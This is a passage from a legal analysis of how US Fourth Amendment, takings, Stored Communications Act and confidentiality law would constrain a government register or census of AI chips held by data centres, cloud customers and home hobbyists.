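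An agency can give a company the chance to contest a demand for records with little extra work. An official issues an administrative subpoena, which is typically a simple form and needs neither a judge's approval nor evidence of an offence. A company that objects can ask a neutral decision-maker, such as an administrative law judge, to quash it. The company faces a penalty only if it loses and still refuses to comply. If the official reasonably suspects that the company will alter the records, the official can guard them until the hearing. Sotomayor expected objections to be rare, and cited a 2002 count of about 335 federal powers to issue such subpoenas.

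The court did not question the hotels' duty to keep the records. Congress could therefore require data-centre operators to keep an up-to-date chip inventory without letting officials read it whenever they liked.

It is less clear whether an agency must offer precompliance review when it sends a form by post. A company that receives a form usually has weeks to ask a court to block it, as the bitcoin miners did in 2024. But a company that refuses without going to court may not learn whether its objection was valid until the government tries to punish it. An agency could remove most of the doubt by explaining on the form how to object and suspending penalties until someone has ruled on the objection.

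### The Corporate Transparency Act

The closest recent test of a mass disclosure duty is the litigation over the Corporate Transparency Act. Congress passed the act to make it harder for criminals to hide behind anonymous companies. It requires companies to identify their "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who controls at least 25 percent of the company or has substantial control over it. Companies must give each owner's name, date of birth, address and identity-document number to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and report changes within 30 days. As originally applied, the act covered millions of companies that nobody suspected of a crime.

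This is very similar in legal form to a compute register, but the act exempted firms with more than 20 employees and over $5 million in annual sales, and those firms own most AI chips.

Courts disagreed about the Corporate Transparency Act's reporting duty. In March 2025 Judge Robert Jonker of the federal district court in western Michigan ruled that it was an unreasonable search, according to Bloomberg Government's *Beneficial Ownership Reports Deemed Unreasonable Search by Judge* (2025). He described the information as "commercially sensitive and historically private", according to the excerpt in *W.D.Mich.: Corporate Transparency Act reporting requirements are an unreasonable search*. He also objected that companies had to judge who exercised "substantial control". A chip count would avoid that problem, because a company can count its chips without making a legal judgement.

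The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Judge Brasher (2025), in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, relied on *Shultz*. The duty applied uniformly to every company that met the definition, so officials could not use it to single out a company, and the information was no more detailed than what banks had to report in 1974. The act also restricted who could see the information and required regular audits of how the Treasury used it. The challenge was to the act as a whole, so a particular company could still argue that the act was unconstitutional in its own case.

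The Eleventh Circuit also held that Congress could pass the act under its power to regulate interstate commerce, because companies are commercial by nature and anonymous dealings affect the national economy. A Texas judge had disagreed and blocked the act in December 2024. Within weeks, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, lifted the block and then restored it, and the Supreme Court suspended the block in January 2025. A register of companies' AI chips should be easier to justify under the commerce power, since buying a $30,000 chip and renting it out is plainly commerce.

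Opponents of the act can reasonably argue that the Eleventh Circuit read *Shultz* too broadly. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Small Business Association of Michigan and Chaldean Chamber* (van Stempvoort, Portinga and Rauh-Bieri, 2026), lawyers for two business groups argue that *Shultz* involved heavily regulated banks and a kind of transaction that Congress had reason to find suspicious. AI companies are not regulated like banks, and owning a GPU is not suspicious. The lawyers also argue that the government cannot search people without suspicion when its main aim is to find evidence of crimes. That argument could threaten a register designed to catch smugglers, though it would have little force against a survey for electricity planning.

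The brief also relies on *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), in which a federal judge temporarily blocked a city law that would have required home-rental websites to hand over details of their hosts every month. The judge thought the law was probably an unreasonable search because it required so much private business data without suspicion of wrongdoing and without limiting the request to what the city needed. Like the Michigan ruling, this decision came from a trial court and does not bind other judges, but a company might make similar arguments against a register that required frequent, detailed reports.

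The act now applies to very few companies. In March 2025 the Treasury used a power in the act to exempt American companies, and a final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and only about their foreign owners. FinCEN estimates that about 28,000 companies will be covered in the first year and that annual reporting costs will fall from about $9 billion to $22 million, according to Sauer and colleagues. A government audit report put the exempted share at more than 99 percent, according to Holland & Knight's *What Happened To FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act?*. FinCEN said it would delete the information that Americans had already submitted.

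On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the act, as MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026) reported. That left the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but not in Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centres and is in the Fourth Circuit. Holland & Knight wrote in June that the Fourth Circuit and two other courts had put their own cases on hold to wait for the final rule.

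The statute itself is still in force, and a later administration could bring American companies back under it, as National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026) points out. Supporters of a compute register might want Congress to set the register's coverage by statute, because a broad power to grant exemptions would let one administration empty the register without repealing the law.

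### Entering a building

Officials generally need a warrant to inspect parts of business premises that are not open to the public if the owner objects. The Supreme Court held this in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). Norman See had been fined for refusing to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant during a routine check of the area, and the Court overturned his conviction.

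*Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) applied the same rule to federal safety inspections. An inspector asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the business, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused, and the Court agreed that the inspector needed a warrant.

Inspectors can get this kind of warrant much more easily than police can get one for a criminal search, because they do not need evidence that the business has broken the law. They only have to show a judge that they chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as drawing 50 data centres at random each year from all those above a certain size. The judge can issue the warrant ex parte (without notifying the company), so the visit can still be a surprise.

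A colocation firm can show an inspector its corridors and cooling plant, but it may not be able to consent to a search of the locked cages that its customers lease. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room. A tenant could make a similar argument about its cage, although the wording of the lease would matter. An inspector who wanted to count every chip in a colocation building should therefore seek each tenant's consent or a warrant that covers the cages.

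### Are data centres closely regulated?

Officials can inspect some industries without a warrant because the government has regulated them so closely that owners cannot expect much privacy. By the time of *Patel*, the Supreme Court had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Lower courts have added others, such as commercial trucking.

*New York v. Burger* (1987), the junkyard case, sets three conditions for warrantless inspections even in these industries. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and the inspections must be necessary to make the regulation work. The law must also be certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant, so owners must know what to expect and inspectors' discretion must be limited. The mining law that the Court upheld required inspections of underground mines at least four times a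 year. The Los Angeles ordinance failed the third condition because police could search one hotel ten times a day and never visit another.

A government lawyer could cite the increasing regulation of data centres, but most of the rules concern electricity or foreign access and would not lead an owner to expect inspections of the servers. Large data centres may have to register with the grid authorities, their foreign customers can trigger export controls, and Congress has just required new reporting of their electricity use. Los Angeles hotels needed licences and had to meet sanitary standards, but Sotomayor dismissed those rules as too similar to the regulations that apply to any business. The Court also looked for a clear risk to the public in the business itself. Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, reads the decision as a restriction on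 the whole exception.

Data centres therefore probably do not qualify today. Dealers in used AI chips might be better candidates. The Court allowed inspections of junkyards partly because they were a major market for stolen cars and parts. If dealers became a major outlet for smuggled chips, Congress could license them and authorise regular checks of their stock.

Congress might also bring the largest data centres within the exception by regulating them much more heavily. In the mining case, *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court said that a long history of regulation was not essential, and gave nuclear power as an example of a new but potentially very dangerous industry. A licensing law for very large clusters, with fixed inspection intervals and a congressional finding that they are dangerous, would make the comparison with nuclear power more plausible. A court would still have to accept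 that the danger was real and that inspectors could not do their job if they needed warrants.

### When the government must pay for access

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, took the farmers' right to keep people out. The state therefore had to pay for it, even though the organisers' access was temporary.

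The Court said that its ruling would generally not prevent ordinary inspections. A search that complies with the Fourth Amendment is not normally a taking, and neither is an occasional trespass. The government can also make access a condition of a permit or other benefit if the access is proportionate and closely related to that benefit. BIS could probably require a data centre to accept visits as a condition of a special export licence. It would have more trouble arguing that permission to run computers at all was a benefit.

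The risk of a taking is greater if officials want to stay on the premises. Under *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), permanently attaching even a small cable-television box to someone else's building can be a taking. A government camera fixed above a server rack, or an office for resident inspectors, would raise the same problem. The government could still do either if it had statutory authority and met the Fourth Amendment's requirements, but it might have to pay for the space. Requiring the company to install and own the camera would make a taking harder to prove.

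### Three demands on one operator

Suppose a cloud provider operates 20,000 H100s in two buildings near Atlanta, where the Eleventh Circuit's ruling applies.

A yearly demand for a provider's total number of chips is very likely to survive a legal challenge. The provider already has the figure, and a count for each chip model reveals little about its business and nothing about what any customer is doing. EIA and BIS each have a statute that probably covers such a demand. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article on the constitutional limits of such schemes, treats reporting of objective measures such as processing power as permissible, and demands for customers' data or subjective assessments as much riskier. The provider's best chance of defeating the demand would be a mistake by the agency, such as using the wrong statute or sending an unapproved form.

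It is harder to predict whether a court would enforce a demand for every chip's serial number and location. If BIS had reason to think that 500 of the chips had gone abroad, it could subpoena the inventory and sales records for an export investigation, and a court would probably reject the provider's objection. A standing duty to file and update all 20,000 entries would be more vulnerable to challenge. Serial numbers add little to an electricity forecast or an industry study, so the duty could fail the *Morton Salt* test for relevance.

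A new statute could solve that problem by making the detection of diverted chips one of its express purposes. The duty would then probably stand in Georgia, because the Eleventh Circuit has upheld a continuing duty to report information that is more personal. The provider would argue that the list would be valuable to thieves and cite the *Airbnb* ruling on bulk demands. Congress could strengthen the government's position by restricting access to the register and asking only for the building where each chip is kept. Requiring a report whenever an engineer moved a server to another rack would add much work and very little information.

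Courts would probably strike down a rule that let inspectors arrive unannounced, with no warrant or review, and punish the provider for refusing them entry. Data centres are not a closely regulated industry, and surprise is less necessary than it would be at a gun shop. The provider's chips fill 2,500 eight-chip servers, each weighing about 130 kilograms, and it could not remove many of them while an inspector went to a judge. Someone could clear a few boxes of smuggled chips out of a warehouse within hours, but the inspector could get an ex parte warrant before going there.

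An unannounced inspection of the provider's buildings under that kind of warrant is likely to be lawful if a statute authorises it. The Defense Production Act authorises such inspections for its own purposes while section 705 is in force. BIS could randomly select some of the companies that answered its survey, ask them for access, and seek a warrant for any that refused.

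## Cloud customers and people who keep chips at home

A cloud provider's records describe its customers as well as its hardware. Suppose a small biotechnology company rents 2,000 H100s for six weeks. The provider's files show the company's name, how it paid, how many chips it used and when. A competitor who saw these files would learn that the company had started training a large model, and might guess which drug it was for.

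If a federal agency demands a cloud provider's whole customer list, the provider can object in its own right because the records belong to it. The Los Angeles hotels won with this kind of objection, even though their registers contained information about guests. The biotechnology company, as a customer, has a weaker constitutional claim and may have to rely on a provider that would rather avoid a dispute with the government.

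### What customers tell a business

The customer's main obstacle is the third-party doctrine, a rule from two Supreme Court decisions that people generally have no Fourth Amendment protection in information they voluntarily gave to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery obtained Mitch Miller's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that he could not object, because he had taken the risk that the banks would pass on what he told them. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police without a warrant had a telephone company record the numbers a robbery suspect dialled from home. The Court held that they did not need one, because he had given the numbers to the company by dialling them.

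The Court first refused to extend the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained a robbery suspect's location records from his phone companies. The Court decided that getting seven days of these records was a search, because they were far more revealing than cheques or dialled numbers and because nobody really chooses to share them, since a phone creates them whenever it is on.

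The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further. After a man took $195,000 from a Virginia credit union, police used a warrant to make Google list the phones that had been within 150 metres of it. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that this was not a search, because the data covered only two hours and Chatrie had turned on the location service himself. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected both arguments and wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would have treated the data as Chatrie's property. Three justices dissented.

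Chatrie may still lose. The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid, and prosecutors may be able to use the evidence anyway if the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

The opinion is somewhat encouraging for cloud customers. Kagan compared the location data to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. But the holding concerns phone locations, and *Miller* and *Smith* remain law. In dissent, Justice Alito asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchase history. He thought such records still fell within the third-party doctrine, but complained that the majority had given no clear way to tell.

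### Usage figures and stored content

Lu, writing before *Chatrie*, divides a cloud provider's information into usage figures and content. Usage figures, such as how much compute a customer bought and logs of when it used the machines, probably have no Fourth Amendment protection, because providers collect them for routine business purposes. Several appeals courts have treated internet addresses the same way. Content, such as training data and models, would remain protected if the customer had encrypted it.

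Lu compares encryption to a lock on a briefcase. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is more like writing a letter in a foreign language, which gives the letter no extra constitutional protection. The usual reply is that an educated reader can translate French but cannot work out a modern encryption key. *Chatrie* makes this dispute less important, because Kagan did not suggest that emails and photographs had to be encrypted to be private.

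The biotechnology company shows the weakness of Lu's distinction for customers, because its usage record exposes the research project without revealing any content. Yet the company would probably fail if it invoked *Carpenter* or *Chatrie*. It ordered 2,000 chips from the provider and expected a bill for them, so it knowingly shared the number. The record is commercially sensitive, but Miller's cheques could also have revealed a business plan, and the record doesn't show where anyone slept or which doctor they visited.

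The company would have a better argument for protecting the labels in a detailed log. An engineer might name a job after the protein the company is studying, and the provider does not need that name to send a bill. Gorsuch's property approach leads to much the same result. He relied on Chatrie's right to edit, export and delete his location history and to keep others out of it. A cloud customer usually has those rights over its files, but cannot delete the provider's copy of an invoice.

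Ordering a provider to examine content also raises a Fourth Amendment problem. The amendment does not normally apply to a private company's search, but the company can become a government agent if officials make it search. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse, which online services must report if they find them but are not required to look for. Several appeals courts have held that services that search voluntarily are not government agents. A law that made cloud providers inspect training data would be much harder to defend. It might also be impossible to obey, since some customers use confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted even from the cloud provider. A provider can count its chips without inspecting customers' data.

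Customers might also have agreed to disclosure in their terms of service, but courts disagree about whether such terms can remove Fourth Amendment protection. One federal judge held that a Microsoft customer had consented to a scan of his stored files. An appeals court held that an internet company's right to look at its customers' emails did not end their expectation of privacy. Lu thinks the terms of the three largest cloud providers, which leave customers in control of their data, may not be enough to remove Fourth Amendment protection.

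### The Stored Communications Act

Congress gave customers some of the protection that the Supreme Court had denied them in *Miller* and *Smith*. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a company that offers storage or processing to the public over a network may not knowingly give the government records about a customer, with certain exceptions. Renting out GPUs fits that description well. A provider that built a data centre for a single AI developer might not be serving "the public", so the act might not cover it.

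The exceptions depend on what the agency wants:

| Information | What a federal agency generally needs |
|---|---|
| Total chips installed or rented out, without customer details | Nothing under this act |
| A customer's name, address, session times, type of service and means of payment | A subpoena, which can be an administrative one if a statute authorises it |
| Other customer records, such as detailed usage logs | The customer's consent, a warrant, or a court order based on specific facts in a criminal investigation |
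| Stored files | A warrant, in practice |

BIS could use a subpoena under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, while that section is in force, to get the names and session times. Those might be enough to expose the biotechnology company's project. It is less clear whether BIS could get the number of chips each customer used. BIS could argue that the number describes the "type" of service, but a court might treat it like the detailed logs. BIS could not get a court order for those logs, because a census is not a criminal investigation.

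These restrictions affect how an agency would design a count. An operator might not be able to lawfully name a customer with more than half its capacity in response to an ordinary survey form. The agency would then need to attach a subpoena or ask Congress for an exception. It could more easily ask a colocation firm to name its tenants, because a firm that rents out floor space and power is probably not providing a computing service.

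States can do less than Congress because a state law cannot override a federal one. Puerto Rico tried to set up a register of people with prepaid mobile phones by ordering phone companies to supply their names, addresses and numbers. In 2014 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Puerto Rico, held that the federal Stored Communications Act blocked Puerto Rico's law because that law required no subpoena or other legal process. A state register of cloud customers would probably face the same objection.

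### New York's demand for every host

In *Airbnb v. City of New York*, a judge temporarily blocked a law that would have collected customer data on a much larger scale. Short-term rentals of whole apartments were mostly illegal in the city, and officials wanted to find the people offering them. The law would have required rental websites to report every short-term rental each month, including the host's name, address, phone number and email, the number of nights rented, and the fees. A website that left out a listing could have owed $1,500, or the past year's fees from that listing if they were higher.

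Airbnb and a competitor, HomeAway, sued before the law took effect. The city argued that the information was about hosts, so the websites had no privacy interest in it. The judge, following the Los Angeles hotel case, disagreed because a business has its own reasons to keep customer records private, such as withholding them from competitors and retaining its customers' trust.

The judge objected mainly to the scale of the demand. Airbnb had handled more than 700,000 bookings in the city in 2016, and the law would have made it give the city a copy of much of its New York database every month, indefinitely. The law also gave the websites no precompliance review. The city said that targeted subpoenas were slower, but it had sent the two companies only 15 of them.

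The websites also relied on the Stored Communications Act, with less success. A federal judge in Oregon had blocked a similar Portland law under that act. But New York's law required websites to get each host's consent, and the websites had already warned hosts in their terms that officials might see their information. The New York judge was not ready to conclude that such consent was invalid.

A government that wanted a list of cloud customers could require providers to put the same consent clause in their contracts. That might satisfy the statute, but providers could still object under their own Fourth Amendment rights. New York settled with Airbnb in 2020 by amending the law to require quarterly reports and exempt some occasional rentals. A cloud law would be safer if it covered only customers renting very large amounts of compute, required their names and chip totals once a year, and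 let providers contest a demand. Most cloud customers rent no AI chips, so collecting the entire customer database every month would bring in much information irrelevant to the count.

### Heat and electricity from a home

People have their strongest Fourth Amendment protection at home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under powerful lamps. They pointed a thermal imager at his house from a car across the street and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually hot. The Supreme Court held that the scan was a search because the agents had used a device that was not in general public use to learn something about the inside of a home that they would otherwise have had to enter to discover. The scan counted as a search even though the image was crude and showed no people.

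An eight-chip H100 server turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so one in a garage would give off as much heat as seven electric space heaters. Inspectors who drove through a suburb with thermal imagers to look for AI servers would be doing almost exactly what the agents did to Kyllo, and would need warrants.

Electricity records could reveal the same server. Naperville, Illinois, which runs its own electricity company, replaced residents' meters with smart meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes. It kept the readings for up to three years, and residents could not opt out. Appliances use power in distinctive patterns, so the readings could help show when people were at home or asleep and what equipment they had. A residents' group sued the city.

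In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting smart-meter readings was a search. The court rejected the city's third-party doctrine argument because the city itself collected the data, so no third party was involved. The judges also doubted that people accept near-constant monitoring just by having electricity at home.

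The residents nevertheless lost, because the Seventh Circuit found the search reasonable. Smart meters help restore power after a failure and let the utility charge less when demand is low. Utility staff, not police, collected the readings, and the city promised not to give customers' data to the police without a warrant or court order. The court warned that its conclusion could change if the city took readings more often or made them easier for other officials to obtain. If an agency searched the readings for AI servers, the court's reasons for allowing the city to collect them would be weaker.

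The first part of the ruling may also become outdated. Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, noted that the court called the collection a search at least until smart meters came into general public use. By 2022, about 72 percent of American electricity meters were smart meters, so the government could argue that they are now in general public use. Residents would reply that electricity companies use the meters to gather data and that the public cannot read a neighbour's meter.

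Ordinary monthly bills have less protection. In *United States v. McIntyre* (2011), the Eighth Circuit, another appeals court, let police obtain traditional meter readings from an electricity company without a warrant. A monthly total is often enough to pick out a server that runs all day, because at full power the server would use about 7,300 kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as eight households. But the total wouldn't prove there was a server, since a pottery business or a cryptocurrency miner might use as much.

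### The hobby-drone register

The United States already has a register of equipment that hobbyists keep at home. In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered owners of small drones to register before flying them outdoors. Owners paid $5, gave their names and home and email addresses, and marked each drone with a registration number. The rule covered drones weighing more than 250 grams, so it applied to many that people had bought as toys.

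John Taylor, a hobbyist, challenged the rule. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. struck it down for model aircraft because Congress had forbidden the FAA in 2012 to make any rule "regarding a model aircraft". The court did not decide that the register invaded anyone's privacy. The FAA offered refunds and let hobbyists ask it to delete their details.

Congress restored the register in December 2017, seven months after the ruling, as part of the annual defence policy act, and hobbyists have had to register ever since. In 2018 Congress also repealed the 2012 prohibition.

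A government that wanted a register of privately owned AI chips could cite this episode as evidence that registering hobbyists is workable once Congress clearly authorises it. The comparison is less helpful on privacy, because the duty to register a drone begins when someone flies it outdoors, where it can hit an aircraft, whereas a GPU can stay in its owner's garage. Machine guns are a closer precedent in that respect, since federal law requires them to be on a national register even if they never leave the owner's house. But Congress had an obvious danger in mind when it passed that law, and it would need to explain what danger a few GPUs posed.

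### Eight GPUs in a garage

Suppose someone buys a used server with eight H100s, puts it in an attached garage and trains models as a hobby. No general law requires the owner to report the server, and neither the economic census nor a BIS industry survey is likely to reach a hobbyist.

Congress could require people who keep chips at home to file a short form. The Fourth Amendment would probably not prevent that, because courts have upheld compulsory census questions about people's homes and incomes. The form would be easiest to defend if it asked only for the number and model of the chips and the answers stayed confidential. An agency would have a harder time finding owners who did not file.

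The agency could start with the dealer that sold the server. The owner would probably have no Fourth Amendment objection to the agency seeing the invoice, unless a later court extends *Chatrie* to purchase histories. The dealer could object to an excessive demand, but the Stored Communications Act would probably not apply, because selling a server is not a computing service. An online marketplace would have a better chance of invoking the act, as HomeAway did in Portland.

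The agency might also ask the electricity company for a list of customers with unusually high monthly use. *McIntyre* would support that request in the states the Eighth Circuit covers, though the case concerned a police investigation of one person, not a search of every household's records. Asking for 15-minute readings would be legally riskier, and using a thermal imager on a home without a warrant would be unlawful under *Kyllo*.

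Software that locates chips raises the same issue. The Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie* that it has treated even the use of a simple radio beeper as a search when the beeper could show whether a particular object was inside a home. Timing a chip's replies over the network might show only that the chip was within 200 kilometres, which would not reveal which building it was in. If the government required chips to report their exact address and then read those reports, it would probably need a warrant, because it would learn that a particular server was in a particular home.

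Officials would also need a warrant to go in and count the chips, unless the owner agreed. The Supreme Court held in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) that housing inspectors need a warrant to enter a home, but that, as with business premises, they can get one without evidence about that particular building. The Court thought inspectors could not efficiently find hazards such as faulty wiring in any other way. A judge might not apply the same standard to a search for GPUs, because they usually leave sales records and electricity bills that officials could check instead. To search for proof that the chips were smuggled, officials would need an ordinary criminal warrant based on evidence about that house.

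An owner who rented the server out online would be easier for BIS to survey, but would also be offering computer processing to the public. The Stored Communications Act would then probably protect the owner's customers in the same way as Amazon's.

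## Trade secrets, forced statements and later use of the data

### What a chip count gives away

A cloud provider with 20,000 H100s would probably prefer its competitors not to know the exact number. A competitor could use it to work out roughly how large a model the provider could train. If the chips ran for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would perform about 6 × 10^25 operations. A customer could judge whether the provider had room for a large order, and a chip seller could see how much the provider depended on its products.

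Competitors would learn more from two yearly reports than from a single one. If the provider's chip count in Ohio rose from 2,000 to 12,000, they would learn that it was expanding there and had spent about $300 million on chips. A breakdown by chip model would also show which chips were old enough to need replacing soon.

Some of these figures are not secret. Companies announce their largest clusters when they want to impress customers or investors, and they cannot then claim that those numbers are confidential. Outsiders also make estimates, such as Epoch AI's for Google's TPUs, but that estimate has a wide range. Google could still argue that the exact number is valuable because a competitor cannot get it from the estimate.

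### When publication is a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners for private property it takes, including some trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered health, safety and environmental data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing the data. A 1978 law let the EPA publish much of it and use it when reviewing competitors' products.

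The Court held that Monsanto's data was property to the extent that state law treated it as a trade secret. Whether publishing it would be a taking depended mainly on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted it. Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not address disclosure of such data, so Monsanto had no good reason to expect secrecy. From then until September 1978, the law let companies mark material as trade secrets and guaranteed its confidentiality. EPA might owe compensation if it published that material. Anyone who applied for a registration after the 1978 change knew that EPA could publish the data, so publication would not be a taking.

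For the years covered by the guarantee, Monsanto could sue for the value of what it had lost, but it could not stop EPA from publishing.

Collecting chip counts is unlikely to be a taking by itself, since counts that officials keep confidential are still secret from competitors. But if an agency collected the counts under a statutory promise of secrecy and a later government published them, the chip holders would have a good claim for compensation.

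The outcome is less certain if Congress announces from the start that it will publish every large operator's total. The government would cite Monsanto's failure to win protection for data submitted after 1978. But the Court described Monsanto as submitting that data voluntarily in exchange for the advantages of a registration. A cloud provider required to report its total would get nothing in exchange, and could argue that the government cannot take a secret merely by giving notice.

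A recent case about drug prices raised a similar problem. Oregon requires manufacturers to report costs, revenue and profits for certain expensive drugs whose prices have risen by 10 percent or more in a year. The state publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By December 2023, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and Oregon had published none of them. The manufacturers' trade association argued that any use of the public-interest exception would be a taking. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Oregon, Washington and other western states, rejected that blanket challenge in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025).

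The AI company xAI has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) objects to the idea that drug companies can expect less secrecy because the government regulates them heavily. Justice O'Connor raised similar doubts in her partial dissent in *Monsanto*, where she pointed out that pesticide companies were regulated at least as heavily after 1972, when the majority thought they could expect confidentiality, as before. Data-centre operators could use either view, since nobody has regulated their computing equipment as closely as drugs or pesticides.

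xAI has had less success with its own lawsuit against a California law that makes AI developers publish information about their training data. A federal judge refused to block the law on 4 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). As Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, report, the judge found xAI's description of its secrets too abstract. The case was before the Ninth Circuit in July, when the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief in favour of public disclosure. A company fighting publication of its chip count could more easily say what the secret was, because it would be a single number.

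### Four kinds of protection after collection

How well a company's answers are protected depends on the law under which an agency collects them. Title 13, which governs the Census Bureau, offers the strongest protection. Under it, officials may use the answers only for statistics, may not publish anything that identifies a business, and may show individual forms only to sworn staff. Wrongful disclosure is punishable by up to five years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025).

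Title 13 also protects the copies of census forms that a company keeps in its own files. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand a company's copies. Congress responded in 1962 by making such copies "immune from legal process", and that rule remains in the U.S. Code.

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 gives similar protection to answers that other agencies collect for statistics under a pledge of confidentiality. EIA's notice for Form EIA-872 invokes this act, according to Voltgrid News. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, an official who wilfully discloses protected answers can get up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The act does not expressly protect a company's own copy, so an investigator might be able to subpoena it. Neither statute would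 stop BIS from subpoenaing the inventory the company used to fill in the form.

EIA's pledge matters a lot in practice. On some older forms without such a pledge, EIA warned companies that the 1974 energy act required it to share their answers with other federal agencies for official purposes, including law enforcement. If EIA dropped the pledge from a chip survey, export inspectors might be able to get the answers even though EIA had asked for them as energy data.

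The Trade Secrets Act offers weaker protection. It makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose business secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to one year in prison. But another law can provide that authority, and the Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that the act did not guarantee confidentiality. The act also does little to stop an agency from using a company's answers to regulate that company.

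The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. Many courts had applied the exemption for confidential information only if disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that the figures were confidential because the shops normally kept them private and the government had promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether information could count as confidential without that promise.

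A cloud provider could meet this test for a chip count it had never announced. But the exemption covers only requests from the public, so it would not keep the count from BIS.

| Law | Could an export inspector use the answer? | Could the public get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Title 13 | No | No, except in totals that identify nobody |
| 2018 statistical confidentiality act | No, with an exception for prosecuting false answers | No, except in totals that identify nobody |
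| Trade Secrets Act | Often | Only if another law authorises disclosure |
| Freedom of Information Act exemption | Yes, since it does not restrict sharing between agencies | Not if the company keeps the figure private and the agency has promised to |

BIS surveys under the Defense Production Act have a separate confidentiality rule, which the President can override for national defence.

### Why statisticians cannot help inspectors

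Suppose a company bought 2,000 chips and reports on a census form that it has 1,400. An export inspector at BIS would want to know where the other 600 went. The Census Bureau could not give the inspector the company's count, even though both agencies belong to the Commerce Department, because Title 13 lets sworn department employees examine the forms only for statistical work.

EIA could not pass the answer on either if it had collected it under the 2018 act. The act's definitions, published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, classify regulatory and law-enforcement uses as non-statistical, along with anything else that affects a particular respondent's "rights, privileges, or benefits". The exception in the U.S. Code for false statements lets an agency refer someone for lying on the form, but it would not allow an honest answer of 1,400 to be used as evidence of smuggling.

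Congress separated statistics from enforcement partly to get better answers. In the 2018 act, it found that declining trust in confidentiality made statistics less accurate and complete. Smugglers might lie on a statistical form regardless, but if inspectors could read the forms, companies with doubtful paperwork would also have a reason to leave chips out, and honest companies would want a lawyer to check every line. EIA's total would become less accurate, and access to the forms might not help BIS much.

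An agency cannot collect answers for statistics and later decide to use them for enforcement. The 2018 act requires a statistical agency to tell the public beforehand if the information it collects could have a non-statistical use, and to keep such information clearly distinct from the rest. Once the agency has pledged confidentiality, it needs the respondent's informed consent to disclose an identifiable answer for another purpose.

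A government that wants both a statistical census and an enforcement register therefore needs two collections with different terms. It can pass data from the register to the statisticians, but not the other way. Tax law already lets the Internal Revenue Service send certain tax information to the Census Bureau for statistical work. If Congress created a chip register at BIS and allowed the same kind of transfer, the Census Bureau could calculate totals without sending companies another form. The accuracy of those totals would depend on what companies were willing to tell an enforcement agency.

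### The wartime census

Congress can repeal a promise of confidentiality, and it has done so before. The 1929 census law limited answers to statistical use and barred publications that identified a business or person (Seltzer 2006). In March 1942 the Second War Powers Act set that protection aside by letting the Commerce Secretary give other agencies individual records, according to Anderson and Seltzer. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the Census Bureau had helped lobby for the change.

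During World War II, while the government was forcing Japanese Americans on the West Coast into internment camps, census officials supplied block-by-block figures showing where Japanese Americans lived, as Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports. These figures were useful even without names. In August 1943, the Secret Service asked the Census Bureau for a list of Japanese Americans in Washington while investigating reported threats to the President, and the bureau provided names.

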